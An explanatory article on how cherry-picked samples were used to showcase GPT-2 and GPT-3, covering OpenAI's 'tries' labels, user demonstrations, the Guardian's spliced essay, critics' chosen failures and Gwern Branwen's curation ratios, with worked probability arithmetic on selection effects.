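# Cherry-picked sample outputs in showcasing large language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

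## The GPT-2 unicorn story and its ten tries (2019)

Cherry-picking a language model's outputs means showing ones chosen for being good or bad as if they were typical. A language model is a computer program that continues or answers a text called the prompt. Each run on the same prompt can produce a different text, or sample, so a presenter can run the model several times and show the result they like best. A chosen sample proves that the model can produce such a text, but to judge how often it does so, readers also need to know how many samples the presenter generated and on how many prompts.

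In February 2019, OpenAI introduced GPT-2 with a news story the model had written about English-speaking unicorns, which was widely reprinted. OpenAI noted above the story that it had taken ten attempts. Questions about cherry-picking also came up with GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023.

### How a language model generates text

GPT-2 handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced the model, treat the probability of a whole text as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each token given all the tokens before it:

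p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The model generates text by working through this product from left to right. It takes the prompt and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position.

In an invented example, the text so far ends in "living in a remote", and the model assigns 50% to "valley", 30% to "village", 15% to "forest" and 5% to all other tokens combined. Half of all runs continue with "valley", and one in twenty continues with one of the unlikely tokens, which include the odd and ungrammatical ones. To exclude unlikely tokens, top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable ones, rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, and draws from those. With k = 2 in the example, "valley" rises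 to 62.5%, "village" rises to 37.5%, and "forest" drops out. OpenAI used k = 40 for the unicorn story, which excluded 50,217 of the 50,257 tokens at every step.

Top-k sampling matters because small risks add up over a long text. If each draw had a 1% chance of picking a token that derails the text, a 256-token passage would avoid this only about 8% of the time. At 0.2% per draw, it would avoid it about 60% of the time. Top-k sampling lowers the risk per draw but doesn't remove it, since a poor choice can still be among the 40 most probable tokens.

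Plain sampling never revises a token. Once a draw has put a wrong name or an impossible date into the text, the model computes every later probability from text that includes the error. Two runs that differ in one early token can therefore produce very different texts. Radford and colleagues show this variation with six continuations of the same blog post about a mint chocolate cake, none of them picked for quality. One continues with a plausible list of ingredients. Another includes an instruction to put the cake dish over a pot of simmering water, apparently to help with the egg whites, and a third changes the subject to a card with kittens on it.

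### The announcement and the story

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Citing the danger of misuse for fake news, impersonation and spam, OpenAI withheld this model and published only a much smaller version, with 117 million parameters. Most readers could therefore see the large model's outputs but could not rerun the prompts, though a few journalists could. VentureBeat got access and printed one continuation for each of three opening lines of its own, including "This is the story of a little dog named Boo", but did not state how many times its staff had run each.

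In the 36-word unicorn prompt, a scientist discovers a herd of unicorns in an unexplored valley in the Andes, and the animals speak perfect English. GPT-2's continuation is nine paragraphs long and reads like a wire-service science story. In it, the species is named Ovid's Unicorn, and an evolutionary biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, keeps the same name and profession throughout and is quoted to the end.

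The errors are easy to find on a second reading. The unicorns are "four-horned", one sentence after the species is named for "their distinctive horn". A mystery is solved after "almost two centuries", although nobody knew of the animals before. Pérez and his companions are exploring a valley, yet the herd is visible "from the air" and close enough to touch. One theory of the animals' origin is circular, since it has the first unicorns arise when a human met a unicorn. The unicorns speak perfect English in the prompt but only "fairly regular English" by the sixth paragraph.

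Whoever chose this text from the ten preferred it to the other nine despite slips such as the unicorns' four horns, which suggests that the discarded texts seemed no better overall.

### Eight samples and seventy tries

The story was one of eight samples in the post. OpenAI labelled each with its number of tries, meaning how many samples were generated before OpenAI chose one to display.

| Subject of the prompt | OpenAI's label | Tries |
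|---|---|---|
| Talking unicorns in the Andes | 10 tries | 10 |
| Theft of a train carriage with nuclear material | first try | 1 |
| Miley Cyrus caught shoplifting | second try | 2 |
| GPT-2 itself | first try | 1 |
| Legolas and Gimli attack the orcs | first try | 1 |
| Homework on the causes of the US Civil War | 5 tries | 5 |
| Acceptance speech of a resurrected John F. Kennedy | 25 tries | 25 |
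| Recycling is bad for the world | 25 tries | 25 |
| All eight | | 70 |

That makes 70 tries for eight texts, and 62 texts that readers of the post never saw.

More tries did not produce cleaner samples. The Kennedy sample breaks off its speech after two paragraphs and turns into an e-mail exchange about how scientists rebuilt the president's brain, at a volume of one and a half cubic centimetres. The recycling sample repeats itself ("get back to basics and get back to basics") and then lists packaging materials at length. OpenAI attributed such differences to how familiar the model was with the subject. It estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about 50% of the time on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*, and warned that the model could do poorly on technical or esoteric material. The labels on the Cyrus and Tolkien samples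 show two good texts in three tries, which fits the estimate, but so few tries would fit almost any estimate. OpenAI did not give a count behind the 50% or define "reasonable".

What can a reader infer from a label of ten tries? Let p be the success rate on a given prompt, that is, the share of single samples that meet some stated standard. One sample fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, n samples all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one good sample in n tries is

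1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is the chance that a single try gives a good sample, the chance of getting at least one in ten tries is 99.9% when p is 0.5, 65% when p is 0.1, and 18% when p is 0.02. With 25 tries, the two lower figures rise to 93% and 40%. When a presenter shows only a good sample, the text may look the same whether the model succeeds half the time or once in 50 tries.

The label "10 tries" is ambiguous. It could mean that someone generated ten samples, read them all and picked the favourite. The other nine may then have been almost as good or they may have been gibberish, so the label is consistent with any success rate from one in ten to ten in ten. It could also mean that someone generated samples one at a time and stopped at the first good one, in which case the previous nine were failures.

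The eight labels yield a pooled success rate only if sampling stopped at the first good text for each prompt. In that case there were eight successes in 70 tries, or about 11%. This figure averages over very different prompts, since the nuclear train, Cyrus, GPT-2 and Tolkien prompts took five tries in total and the other four took 65. For the unicorn prompt alone, a first success on the tenth try is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate from about 0.3% to about 34%.

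The evidence is mixed on whether "ten tries" means the best of ten samples or the first good one after nine failures. Radford and colleagues printed the same story in the appendix of their paper with the caption "Cherry pick of 10 samples", which suggests the best of ten. The post's "first try" and "second try" suggest that someone kept generating samples until one was good. But the larger labels are 5, 10, 25 and 25. Someone who stopped at the first good text would sometimes stop at 7 or 13, so these round numbers look more like batch sizes fixed beforehand. Perhaps OpenAI's staff tried a prompt once or twice and generated a batch when that failed. In that case, the 11% has no clear meaning, and it would be a mistake to quote it as GPT-2's success rate.

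### Choosing the prompts

A count of tries for one prompt leaves out the other prompts that the presenter tried and dropped. OpenAI conceded something like this in a footnote, admitting that it had chosen the samples by hand and was "engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", but it maintained that they were "not too unrepresentative of the sampling process". It did not state how many prompts the eight samples came from.

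The number of prompts tried can matter more than the number of tries per prompt. If a presenter runs 100 different prompts once each on a model with a 5% success rate, about five good texts will come out, and the presenter can truthfully label each one "first try". With 40 prompts, ten tries each and a 2% success rate, the formula above gives about seven prompts with at least one good text, enough to fill a page much like OpenAI's with accurate labels. Nothing suggests that OpenAI went through prompts on this scale, and the estimate of 50% on familiar topics is evidence against it, but the labels alone are not enough to rule it out. Even on the stopping reading, the pooled 11% is more likely too high than too low as a success rate for all the prompts OpenAI tried, because it leaves out the failures on prompts that never produced a good text.

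The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay that asked the organisation to open-source its model, made this objection at the time, noting that besides hand-picking the best of several samples, OpenAI had used a prompt that "is also itself cherry-picked". A commenter named lucidium, writing under a post by latkes (2019) on the community site MetaFilter, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, wondered whether OpenAI had picked unicorns because GPT-2's weak grasp of how the world works made all of its output slightly fantastical. An impossible detail can pass for invention in a story about talking unicorns, but it would be a mistake in an account of the Civil War.

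Radford and colleagues, however, presented the unicorn prompt as a hard case because it was unlike the training data, and added that the quality of samples on such contexts "is generally lower". On that view, the choice of prompt worked against the model. Both points can be true, since a subject can be rare in the training data and still be one where readers forgive a lot.

The page's layout added a third round of selection. By default it showed only the unicorn story, one of eight samples, and hid the others behind short clickable lines above it. Another commenter in the same discussion, dbx, missed them on a first visit. Readers who did not click saw a sample that had taken a fairly high number of tries, but not the three that had each taken only one.

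### What readers could check

The simplest complaint about the post is that it showed readers eight texts and none of the 62 that OpenAI discarded. OpenAI had used the texts to argue that the model was too dangerous to publish, so the complaint applies to its release policy as well as its science. A spammer can automate the whole process if a usable fake article takes one try, but if it takes 25, somebody has to read 25 articles and choose. OpenAI recognised this in its May 2019 update, which listed the ease of generating coherent text and the role of humans in the process among the factors behind its release decisions.

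OpenAI's unusual amount of disclosure counts against the complaint. It gave the number of tries beside every sample, admitted the selection in its footnote, and listed typical failures such as repetition, abrupt changes of topic and fires that burn under water. The paper also printed uncurated samples, in which neither the prompts nor the outputs were hand-picked. Radford and colleagues drew five articles at random from web pages held back from training and showed how both the smallest model and GPT-2 continued them.

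These uncurated texts are mostly fluent but full of false statements. GPT-2 continues an article on Muslim Spain with a victory of "Ferdinand IX" at Poitiers in March 1189. It continues a regimental history with a captain born in 1829 "during the Revolution", and an explanation of the game *Pac-Man* with ghosts that fire projectiles. The smallest model does visibly worse, and its continuation of the regimental history switches to a news report from Moscow. The uncurated samples are better evidence than the unicorn story about GPT-2 in general, but weaker evidence about the unicorn prompt. Each continuation had 768 tokens of a real article to build on, while the unicorn story had only 36 words.

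The same paper has a better example of how to show selected outputs than the unicorn story, which came with the number of tries but no success rate. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on factual questions and printed the 30 answers to which it had assigned the highest probability, 22 of which are correct. They also gave its score on the full set of questions, 4.1%. The 30 answers are as unrepresentative as any cherry-picked story, but readers can see that 22 in 30 is not typical because the paper states how the answers were selected and gives the overall score.

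OpenAI also published raw output from the full model while withholding the model itself. The instructions for its *gpt-2* code pointed to a file of unfiltered samples generated without a prompt. Comparing these samples with the blog post was not quite fair to the model, because they were generated without truncation, while the unicorn story used top-k truncation with k = 40. A later version of *gpt-2* added samples with k = 40. In May 2019, OpenAI released a much larger set of about two million samples. It covered four model sizes, each with and without top-k truncation, with about 250,000 samples per combination. OpenAI intended the set mainly for research on detecting machine-written text, but anyone could also take a thousand samples from the full model at k = 40 and count how many were coherent.

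The charge of concealment is weak. OpenAI revealed more about its selection than a reader of a product announcement could expect, and within three months it had published more raw output than one person could reasonably read. The narrower complaint, that neither the post nor the paper includes the other nine unicorn texts, still holds. Those texts would have filled a few pages and shown whether the displayed story was the only good one.

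For most of that year, outsiders could not generate their own samples from the full model. In September leogao2 (2019) published a run of the unicorn prompt on the small 117-million-parameter model. The sample starts as a tidy story in which a Dr. David Siegel of UC San Diego studies six unicorns, brought to their valley from "other parts of North America, such as the Andes Mountains", then changes to a report on alcohol deaths. leogao2 also used different settings from OpenAI's, namely beam search with k = 2 and a penalty on repetition. Beam search follows several candidate continuations in parallel and favours the most probable one. The page calls the sample "unmodified", which means it was not edited but does not show how many runs came before it. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019, according to Wikipedia's *GPT-2*, after which anyone with the hardware could repeat the ten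 tries. Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented with GPT-2, reported how many samples it took to find one worth showing.

### The label in reprints

By then the story had long been circulating without its label. On 15 February 2019, the day after the announcement, McCall (2019) reprinted the opening on the popular science site IFLScience, in *This AI Tool Is So Terrifying, Its Creators Don’t Want To Release*. McCall called it "an example piece" and didn't mention the ten tries or any selection, but included OpenAI's list of typical failures and its remark that the model did better on familiar subjects. Seattle Review of Books (2019) introduced the text with the words "GPT-2 then wrote".

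Platypus Innovation Blog's *GPT-2* (2019) was more careful and warned that the researchers had "filtered out the duds", but its heading above the story changed OpenAI's "machine-written, 10 tries" to "machine written!". VentureBeat repeated OpenAI's estimate that roughly 50% of first attempts gave a coherent and interesting result, but left out that the estimate applied only to subjects well represented in the training data. The unicorn story, which took ten tries, was not about such a subject.

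## GPT-3 demonstrations: chosen successes and chosen failures (2020)

In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. On 11 June the company announced a service that let outsiders send prompts to the model over the internet, at first by invitation only. OpenAI's staff had picked the GPT-2 samples that most readers saw, but invited users picked many of the GPT-3 samples. These users often did not state how many attempts a sample had taken, as the "10 tries" label on GPT-2's unicorn story had done, and people on the waiting list could not rerun the prompts.

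### Demonstrations on Twitter

Sharif Shameem, a programmer who got access by asking for it on Twitter, made one of the most widely shared demonstrations. He described the process in a Latent Space podcast interview, *The AI Founder Gene*. He first had GPT-3 complete JavaScript functions, then gave it harder ones until he learned that it failed on logic too complicated to fit in a single sentence. He then built a web page that sent a plain-English description to GPT-3 and ran the code that came back. He posted a 30-second video of it, which got about 20,000 likes overnight.

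The video was good evidence that GPT-3 could write working code, since viewers could see the result on screen, but poor evidence of how often the code worked. In a tweet of 13 July, which AIhub reprinted, Shameem wrote that he had needed only two examples in the prompt and that there had been "a few exceptions", such as code for tables that exceeded a length limit. He didn't say how many exceptions or attempts there were.

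Other people then selected from what users had posted. The newsletter Dynamically Typed gathered "some of the coolest demos" in *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm*, for readers who mostly had no access to the model. Some users also selected for reasons other than quality. Janelle Shane, a researcher with early access, tweeted that she filtered out "the problematic stuff" as best she could before posting, so her posts understated how often the model produced offensive text.

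### The file drawer

Some users worried that they were fooling themselves, and compared the shared transcripts to the "file drawer" problem in science. Researchers publish the experiments that found an effect and leave the others in a drawer, so the published record exaggerates the effect even if every experiment is reported honestly. GPT-3 users could easily select results in a similar way without meaning to. The model's output was random by default, so they could retry until they got a good answer. They could also trim a text where it went wrong. Users then posted the interesting transcripts, and readers shared the most interesting of those.

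A little arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. Let p be the success rate, a the share of successes that users post, and b the share of failures that they post. Then successes make up this share of all posts:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose, as an invented example, that GPT-3 succeeds 2% of the time and that users, without lying or retrying any prompts, post half of their successes and 1% of their failures. About half of all posts then show a success. If each success also gets 20 times as many views as a failure, successes make up about 95% of what readers see.

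The formula also applies to critics. If a model succeeds 90% of the time, and critics post half of the failures and 1% of the successes, about 85% of their posts show a failure.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's own paper was more careful than most of the posts and than its GPT-2 announcement. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) includes four poems titled "Shadows on the Way", which GPT-3 wrote in the style of Wallace Stevens. Brown, Mann and colleagues call the poems uncurated because they experimented with "a few prompts", settled on one, generated four samples and printed all four. They also cut each text off where the model began a new title or broke into prose commentary. They had still chosen the prompt, however, and readers can't see what the rejected prompts produced.

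In two smaller demonstrations, Brown and colleagues included every prompt they tried and didn't retry any. In the first, GPT-3 had to use invented words in a sentence after reading a definition, and the examples were all written in one sitting. All five of GPT-3's sentences are at least plausible, though the last is awkward. Given that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". In the second, GPT-3 corrected English grammar. One of the printed corrections is wrong, because it changed a sentence about renting a house cheap into one about renting a house. A selected set of examples would probably have left that error out.

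The paper's most quoted result was that people could hardly tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. The choice of which articles to show them could have decided this result. Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines and subtitles from newser.com, put three earlier news articles into the prompt to show the model the genre, and generated five articles per headline. A program then chose the one closest in word count to the human article, "to prevent human cherry-picking". About 80 participants judged a mixture of real and generated articles and were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A separate group, shown articles from a deliberately bad model, was right 86% of the time.

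The program therefore chose each GPT-3 article in the test from five by length, without regard to quality. Matching the length may still have helped the model a little, since an article that stopped after two sentences would have lost to a full-length one. This effect seems too weak to explain a result so close to chance, and the participants also did little better than chance on GPT-3's longer articles.

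Brown and colleagues printed in full the article that participants found hardest to identify (12% accuracy) and the one they found easiest (61%). These are chosen samples too, but readers know that they are the two extremes and that average accuracy was 52%.

OpenAI also published a file of unfiltered GPT-3 samples, as it had for GPT-2. The model generated them without a prompt, so they show what its raw text looked like but can't be used to estimate its success rate on web code or any other task in the demonstrations.

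### Users who gave rates

A few users estimated how much output they had discarded. Max Woolf, who had developed text-generation tools for GPT-2, used GPT-3 to write joke tweets and found 30–40% of them usable, compared with 5–10% for GPT-2. Willison (2020) quoted these figures on his blog on 18 July, along with Woolf's conclusion that a failure rate of 60–70% is "patently unsuitable for a production application".

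Woolf's figures are one person's estimates of what is funny, but they show how displaying only the best tweets can hide the difference between two models. At his rates, a user needs to generate about three tweets with GPT-3 to get a usable one, and between 10 and 20 with GPT-2. If someone generates ten tweets with each model and shows only the best, the chance of having at least one usable tweet is 97–99% with GPT-3 and 40–65% with GPT-2. GPT-3's success rate per tweet is about five times as high, but its chance of producing a usable tweet in ten tries is only about twice as high. With 50 tries each, both models would almost always produce at least one.

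In *GPT-3*, a post on how prompts affect the quality of fiction, Arram Sabeti published the first five stories the model wrote for each of four prompts, and wrote that the examples "contain no cherry picking". The prompts shared a title and an invented author but had different opening lines, from "Here is an award winning short story" to "I wrote this short story plz enjoy" and one weaker still. Sabeti disclosed that he had trimmed some long sentences and left out four of his 24 tries because GPT-3 wrote something other than a story, such as a copyright notice. About 83% of the tries therefore produced a story.

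Sabeti had ranked the prompts beforehand by the quality he expected, and judged that the results matched his ranking. This is weak evidence for the ranking, because he had only five texts per prompt and knew which prompt had produced each text when he graded it. The texts are much better evidence of what GPT-3 typically wrote, because they include the dull openings as well as the good ones.

### The Guardian's essay

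On 8 September 2020 The Guardian published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" According to a note below the text, GPT-3 had produced eight essays, and the editors had chosen "to pick the best parts of each" (quoted in Dale, 2020, *GPT-3*). According to Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*, a student named Liam Porr generated the eight drafts, and the opinion editor Amana Fontanella-Khan combined them. The prompt specified which position to argue and supplied the introduction.

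Splicing passages from several outputs is a stronger kind of selection than choosing the best of eight. The unicorn story was one continuous sample, so it proved that GPT-2 could produce that text. No single run produced the Guardian's essay, so it shows only that GPT-3 could write the individual passages. Their order and the transitions between them may be as much the editors' work as the model's.

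Suppose an essay has five parts, each part of a draft comes out well half the time, and parts from different drafts fit together. A whole draft then comes out well about 3% of the time, and there is a 22% chance that at least one of eight drafts does. An editor who can combine parts from all eight drafts can assemble a good essay 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why readers learn little from a count of eight drafts once an editor has mixed them.

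Critics objected on the day of publication. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) criticized the newspaper for publishing neither the original drafts nor a list of its edits. It quoted the science writer Martin Robbins, who compared the method to pasting together lines from spam e-mails and claiming the spammers had written *Hamlet*. The drafts were still unpublished when Dale wrote his column, and he suspected some were "interesting" only because they made little sense.

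Fontanella-Khan defended the piece in her interview with Tobitt. She had wanted to show the range of styles in the drafts, thought that printing all eight would be too much, and had edited GPT-3 as she would edit a human writer. She called the result representative of "what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be". Her comparison is reasonable for ordinary newspaper work, although columnists rarely submit eight versions. But readers of a normal column want a good argument and don't much care which sentences the editor kept, whereas the headline presented this essay as an example of what a machine had written, so the editing mattered a great deal. The newspaper could have printed the spliced essay and linked to the drafts.

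### Marcus and Davis's chosen failures

Critics of GPT-3 also chose their examples. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had asked OpenAI for access without success, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, their article in MIT Technology Review of 22 August 2020, included six failures. In one, someone absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues: "You are now dead." In another, someone wants to move a dining table through a narrow doorway, and GPT-3 has them saw the door in half and remove the top.

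The article linked to a complete list of tests but didn't give the score. The list, Marcus and Davis's *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, includes all 157 tests, even those with typing errors in the prompt. They graded 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. These totals are, as they say, "essentially meaningless", because they had designed the questions to be hard, then tried them on *AI Dungeon*, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every question that the game answered reasonably. They kept no record of the dropped questions. OpenAI's GPT-2 post had also left out the dropped prompts, but Marcus and Davis's selection made the model look worse, not better.

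The list also shows how much depended on which run they printed. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, with different temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly GPT-3 picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most probable token, so a prompt should give the same text every time. At 0.7 it picks at random, weighted towards the more probable tokens. For two of the six printed failures, the other run of the same prompt was a success. In the successful run of the table prompt, GPT-3 has the person take the table apart. In that of a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, the cigarette butt gets stuck in the glass, while the printed version changes the subject to the Cremation Association of North America.

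For 75 prompts the list contains a run at each setting. Counting Marcus and Davis's own grades, with "flawed" as no success, gives very different scores depending on which run one reports:

| Run reported for each of the 75 prompts | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | 50 | 67% |
| Temperature 0 | 45 | 60% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 23 | 31% |
| The worse of the two | 18 | 24% |

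By choosing one real output for each prompt, an enthusiast could have reported a success rate of 67% and a critic 24%. The grades are also debatable. Marcus and Davis failed a continuation in which a diner without a spoon asks to share a neighbour's, reasoning that nobody does this in a restaurant. They also failed texts that began correctly but drifted into nonsense a sentence later, which probably lowered the scores more for the runs at temperature 0.7.

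### Presence and absence of an ability

Gwern Branwen objected to the screening because *AI Dungeon*'s makers had trained its model further on adventure stories and the game changed prompts behind the scenes. He also said that the game's first reply to a custom prompt came from GPT-2. He argued that failures in the game meant little, and that GPT-3 itself later solved half of the questions the game had failed. The list roughly supports him, since 71 of 157 runs (45%) succeeded, and two-thirds of the prompts with two runs succeeded at least once.

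He argued more broadly that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A failure may come from a badly worded prompt or an unsuitable setting, so a critic should try several of each before concluding that the model lacks an ability. For one example on their list, Marcus and Davis asked GPT-3 how many people remain when 38 of 60 potential jurors are released, and it answered 12. They then noticed a stray space at the end of the prompt. Without it, GPT-3 correctly answered 22.

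Temperature can hide an ability in the same way. Suppose a model gives a wrong continuation a probability of 40% and each of three correct ones 20%. At temperature 0 it picks the wrong one every time, so repeating the test adds nothing. Sampling from those probabilities would produce a correct continuation 60% of the time.

The first half of the principle, that a success proves an ability, holds only if guessing is an unlikely explanation. Marcus and Davis report that GPT-3 solved the grape juice problem once they reworded it as a choice between "a dangerous mixture" and "a safe mixture". Random guessing would be right half the time, and over five rewordings it would be right at least once 97% of the time. Someone who keeps rewording until the right answer appears must also already know it, and may put part of it into the prompt. Shameem's web pages are much better evidence of an ability,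 since working code is very unlikely to appear by chance.

Failed samples can't prove that a model lacks an ability, but they can be evidence that it does. If 300 independent samples on one prompt all fail, the success rate on that prompt is very probably below 1%. Failures across different wordings and settings are stronger evidence, because they make it less likely that a particular wording or setting is to blame. Marcus and Davis asked what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse on Earth, in four versions with two settings each, and GPT-3 failed all eight times. Those failures are stronger evidence against GPT-3 than the sawn door, a mistake it didn't make with the other setting.

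Much of the dispute comes from treating two claims as one. Marcus and Davis wrote that readers "can never really trust" what GPT-3 says, and a handful of failures on easy questions is enough to support that, however they found them. They also wrote that it has "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world. Chosen failures can't establish this second claim, and some successes on their list count against it. In one, GPT-3 recognises from a building's sign that a walker has gone too far and reached the wrong town.

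Branwen's principle doesn't show that GPT-3 is reliable. Of the 50 prompts that succeeded at least once, only 18 succeeded at both settings. Marcus and Davis pointed out that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. This matters less when answers are easy to check. If GPT-3 writes a correct function once in 20 tries, a programmer who can test the code has a 95% chance of getting one within 60 tries. Someone who asks whether a drink is safe can also generate 60 answers, but can't tell which are right.

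## How Gwern and others reported their selection (2019 to 2022)

Gwern Branwen published large collections of writing by GPT-2 and GPT-3 on his website. He began with poems from versions of GPT-2 that he had fine-tuned on poetry. In June 2020, with early access to GPT-3, he started a long page of its poems, parodies, stories and dialogues. He told readers that he had chosen most of them because he liked them.

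### What Branwen disclosed

In a passage about copyright, Branwen describes the completions on his GPT-3 page as "all curated and carefully prompted". As he reads US law, a text needs some small human contribution to qualify for copyright, and choosing which outputs to keep is enough. On that reading, nobody would own a dump of random samples, but he owned his selection, which he released into the public domain.

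Gwern's notes on procedure are more useful for judging GPT-3. He set his own words in bold and left GPT-3's words unedited. If he disliked a passage, he deleted all of it and generated a new one. This was milder than what the Guardian's editors did with their eight drafts, but he could still choose at several points within one text. He guessed that the samples were "roughly best-of-2 on average" but warned that this was not a strict count, because he had kept changing prompts and settings.

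Gwern described his settings in general terms rather than for each sample. He used the largest GPT-3 model unless he noted otherwise, with a high temperature, a slight repetition penalty and light top-p truncation. Top-p truncation keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95%.

Some samples have their own notes, several of which describe failures. One story about a cat that steals the sun came from the second-largest model because the largest kept returning errors. When asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a request taken from Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence, GPT-3 kept repeating the same few lines. Branwen printed that attempt, changed the formatting and printed the next one. It has 14 lines, but he pointed out that many come from famous poems. GPT-3 also got Turing's addition problem wrong in both dialogues. Branwen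 reported that he never got a new version of "Jabberwocky" with any setting, and he listed proverbs and imitations of E. E. Cummings and Dr. Seuss among the weakest results.

Branwen sent readers to OpenAI for unselected text. In his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he urged them to skim its random GPT-3 samples "or better yet" his own, because he thought benchmarks missed much of what the model could do. A reader on the forum LessWrong wanted raw output from Branwen's prompts, to estimate "how many oysters you have to pick through to find the pearls". Branwen replied that GPT-3's web interface failed too often to generate, say, 100 long completions of one prompt, and that he had been too busy exploring prompts to write a program for it. That explains why he didn't publish 100, but even ten consecutive poems from one prompt would have shown readers whether good ones were common or rare.

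### Samples read for each one shown

Branwen did give an estimate of how much he discarded. He treated the quality of fiction as "a curation problem", and asked how many samples he had to read to find one worth showing. At one extreme, a program that picks letters at random would need an astronomical number of tries to produce a page of Shakespeare. At the other, a reasonably intelligent person can write one plausible page in one try. He placed language models between the two:

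| Generator | Samples read for one worth showing |
|---|---|
| Markov chain, which picks each word from the few before it | millions |
| char-RNN, an older neural network that writes letter by letter | thousands |
| Smallest GPT-2, trained further on poetry | a few hundred |
| Largest GPT-2, trained further on poetry | 50–100 |
| GPT-3, with a well-developed prompt | 3–5 |

The first two rows are rough orders of magnitude for a coherent or pleasing page. The last three come from his own work with poems.

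These ratios show the difference between two models, which a gallery of the best results can hide, as with Max Woolf's joke tweets. To find 20 good poems, Branwen would have had to read 1,000 to 2,000 from the largest GPT-2, but only 60 to 100 from GPT-3.

Branwen's ratios are estimates, and he kept no log. He alone decided what was worth showing, and his standard may have risen as the models improved, in which case the ratios understate the progress. His guess of "best-of-2" for the GPT-3 page doesn't quite match the three to five samples per poem, but both could be right because the page also includes dialogues and stories.

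The GPT-3 ratio also applies only after he had found a good prompt. Suppose he read 40 samples while improving a prompt and then found four good poems among the next 20. The ratio would be one in five for the finished prompt but one in 15 for the whole session. GPT-2 also took work that its ratio leaves out, since he had to train it on poetry first. The comparison is therefore between two models he had put effort into preparing, and it doesn't show what a newcomer would have got from either.

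### The "best of" setting

GPT-3's interface had a setting called "best of", which is easy to confuse with selection by a person. When it was set to 20, the service generated 20 completions and returned the one with the highest probability under the model, without anyone reading the other 19. It calculated each completion's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

A likely text can still be bad. In a hypothetical example, a poem has just repeated a line, and GPT-3 gives each token of another repetition a probability of 90% and each token of an original line 30%. Over ten tokens, the repetition is about 59,000 times as probable as the original line. If one of the 20 completions repeats the line, the setting will select it over the original ones.

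Branwen ran into this problem with poetry, where the setting made loops and memorized poems more common on the largest model. He got better results by leaving it off until a poem had several distinct lines and then using best of 5. He found it more helpful for questions with one right answer, but it didn't always help with those. He asked GPT-3 to explain why "Brick and Morty" would be a funny name for the shops of Adult Swim, the television channel that broadcasts *Rick and Morty*. With the setting as high as 20, he printed four explanations, all wrong. Some of the discarded completions may have been right, since the most likely answer isn't always the most accurate.

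"Best of 20" can therefore mean that a person read 20 texts and picked a favourite, or that the service picked one by probability. Selection by a person usually makes the model look better than it typically is, while selection by probability can make it look worse.

### Selection in bits

The number of tries is a suitable measure when a writer picks among whole texts, but some writers chose many times within one text. Janus, a pseudonymous writer, made long stories with GPT-3 in a program called Loom, which offers several continuations at each point and lets the user pick one to build on. Janus reported the amount of selection in bits. Picking one of n equally available options counts as log₂(n) bits: 2 bits for four options, 3.3 for ten and 6.6 for a hundred. The total for a text is the sum of the bits from each choice.

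If a user picks one of four paragraphs ten times in a row, the choices add up to 20 bits of selection. The user has read only 40 paragraphs but has chosen one of about a million possible paths. If one paragraph in four is good, an unselected story would have ten good paragraphs about once in a million runs. A label giving only the number of paragraphs read would make the selection look much weaker than it was.

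Branwen's ratios can also be converted to bits of selection. Finding one poem worth showing took roughly 8 bits with the smallest GPT-2, 5.6 to 6.6 with the largest, and 1.6 to 2.3 with GPT-3.

In 2022, Scott Alexander quoted one of Janus's stories on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and commenters discussed how selective Janus had been. The story imitates a work of *Harry Potter* fan fiction, and its characters seem close to realising that a program is generating them. One commenter couldn't tell how impressed to be without knowing how many branches Janus had considered, and wondered how much of the effect came from "humans tirelessly mining the search space". Another explained the count in bits and guessed that Janus made the story before having code to calculate it.

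A third commenter objected that the count leaves out abandoned searches. Suppose a writer gets a decent text after 4 bits of selection, looks through hundreds of alternatives, finds nothing better and publishes the first text. Under Janus's method, the text would be labeled 4 bits, although choosing it over hundreds of others takes more than 6 bits. The commenter compared this to running 20 scientific tests and reporting only the one with a striking result. Someone replied that Janus did count the process, with 2 bits for every choice among four paragraphs. That doesn't answer the objection, because it counts only the choices that led to the published text.

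The 4 bits are still informative, since a writer who stopped at that point would have had the same text. But readers who take the text as typical of what 4 bits of selection can produce will expect too much, because it was chosen over hundreds of others. A presenter can avoid this by reporting both the bits along the published path and the total number of samples read.

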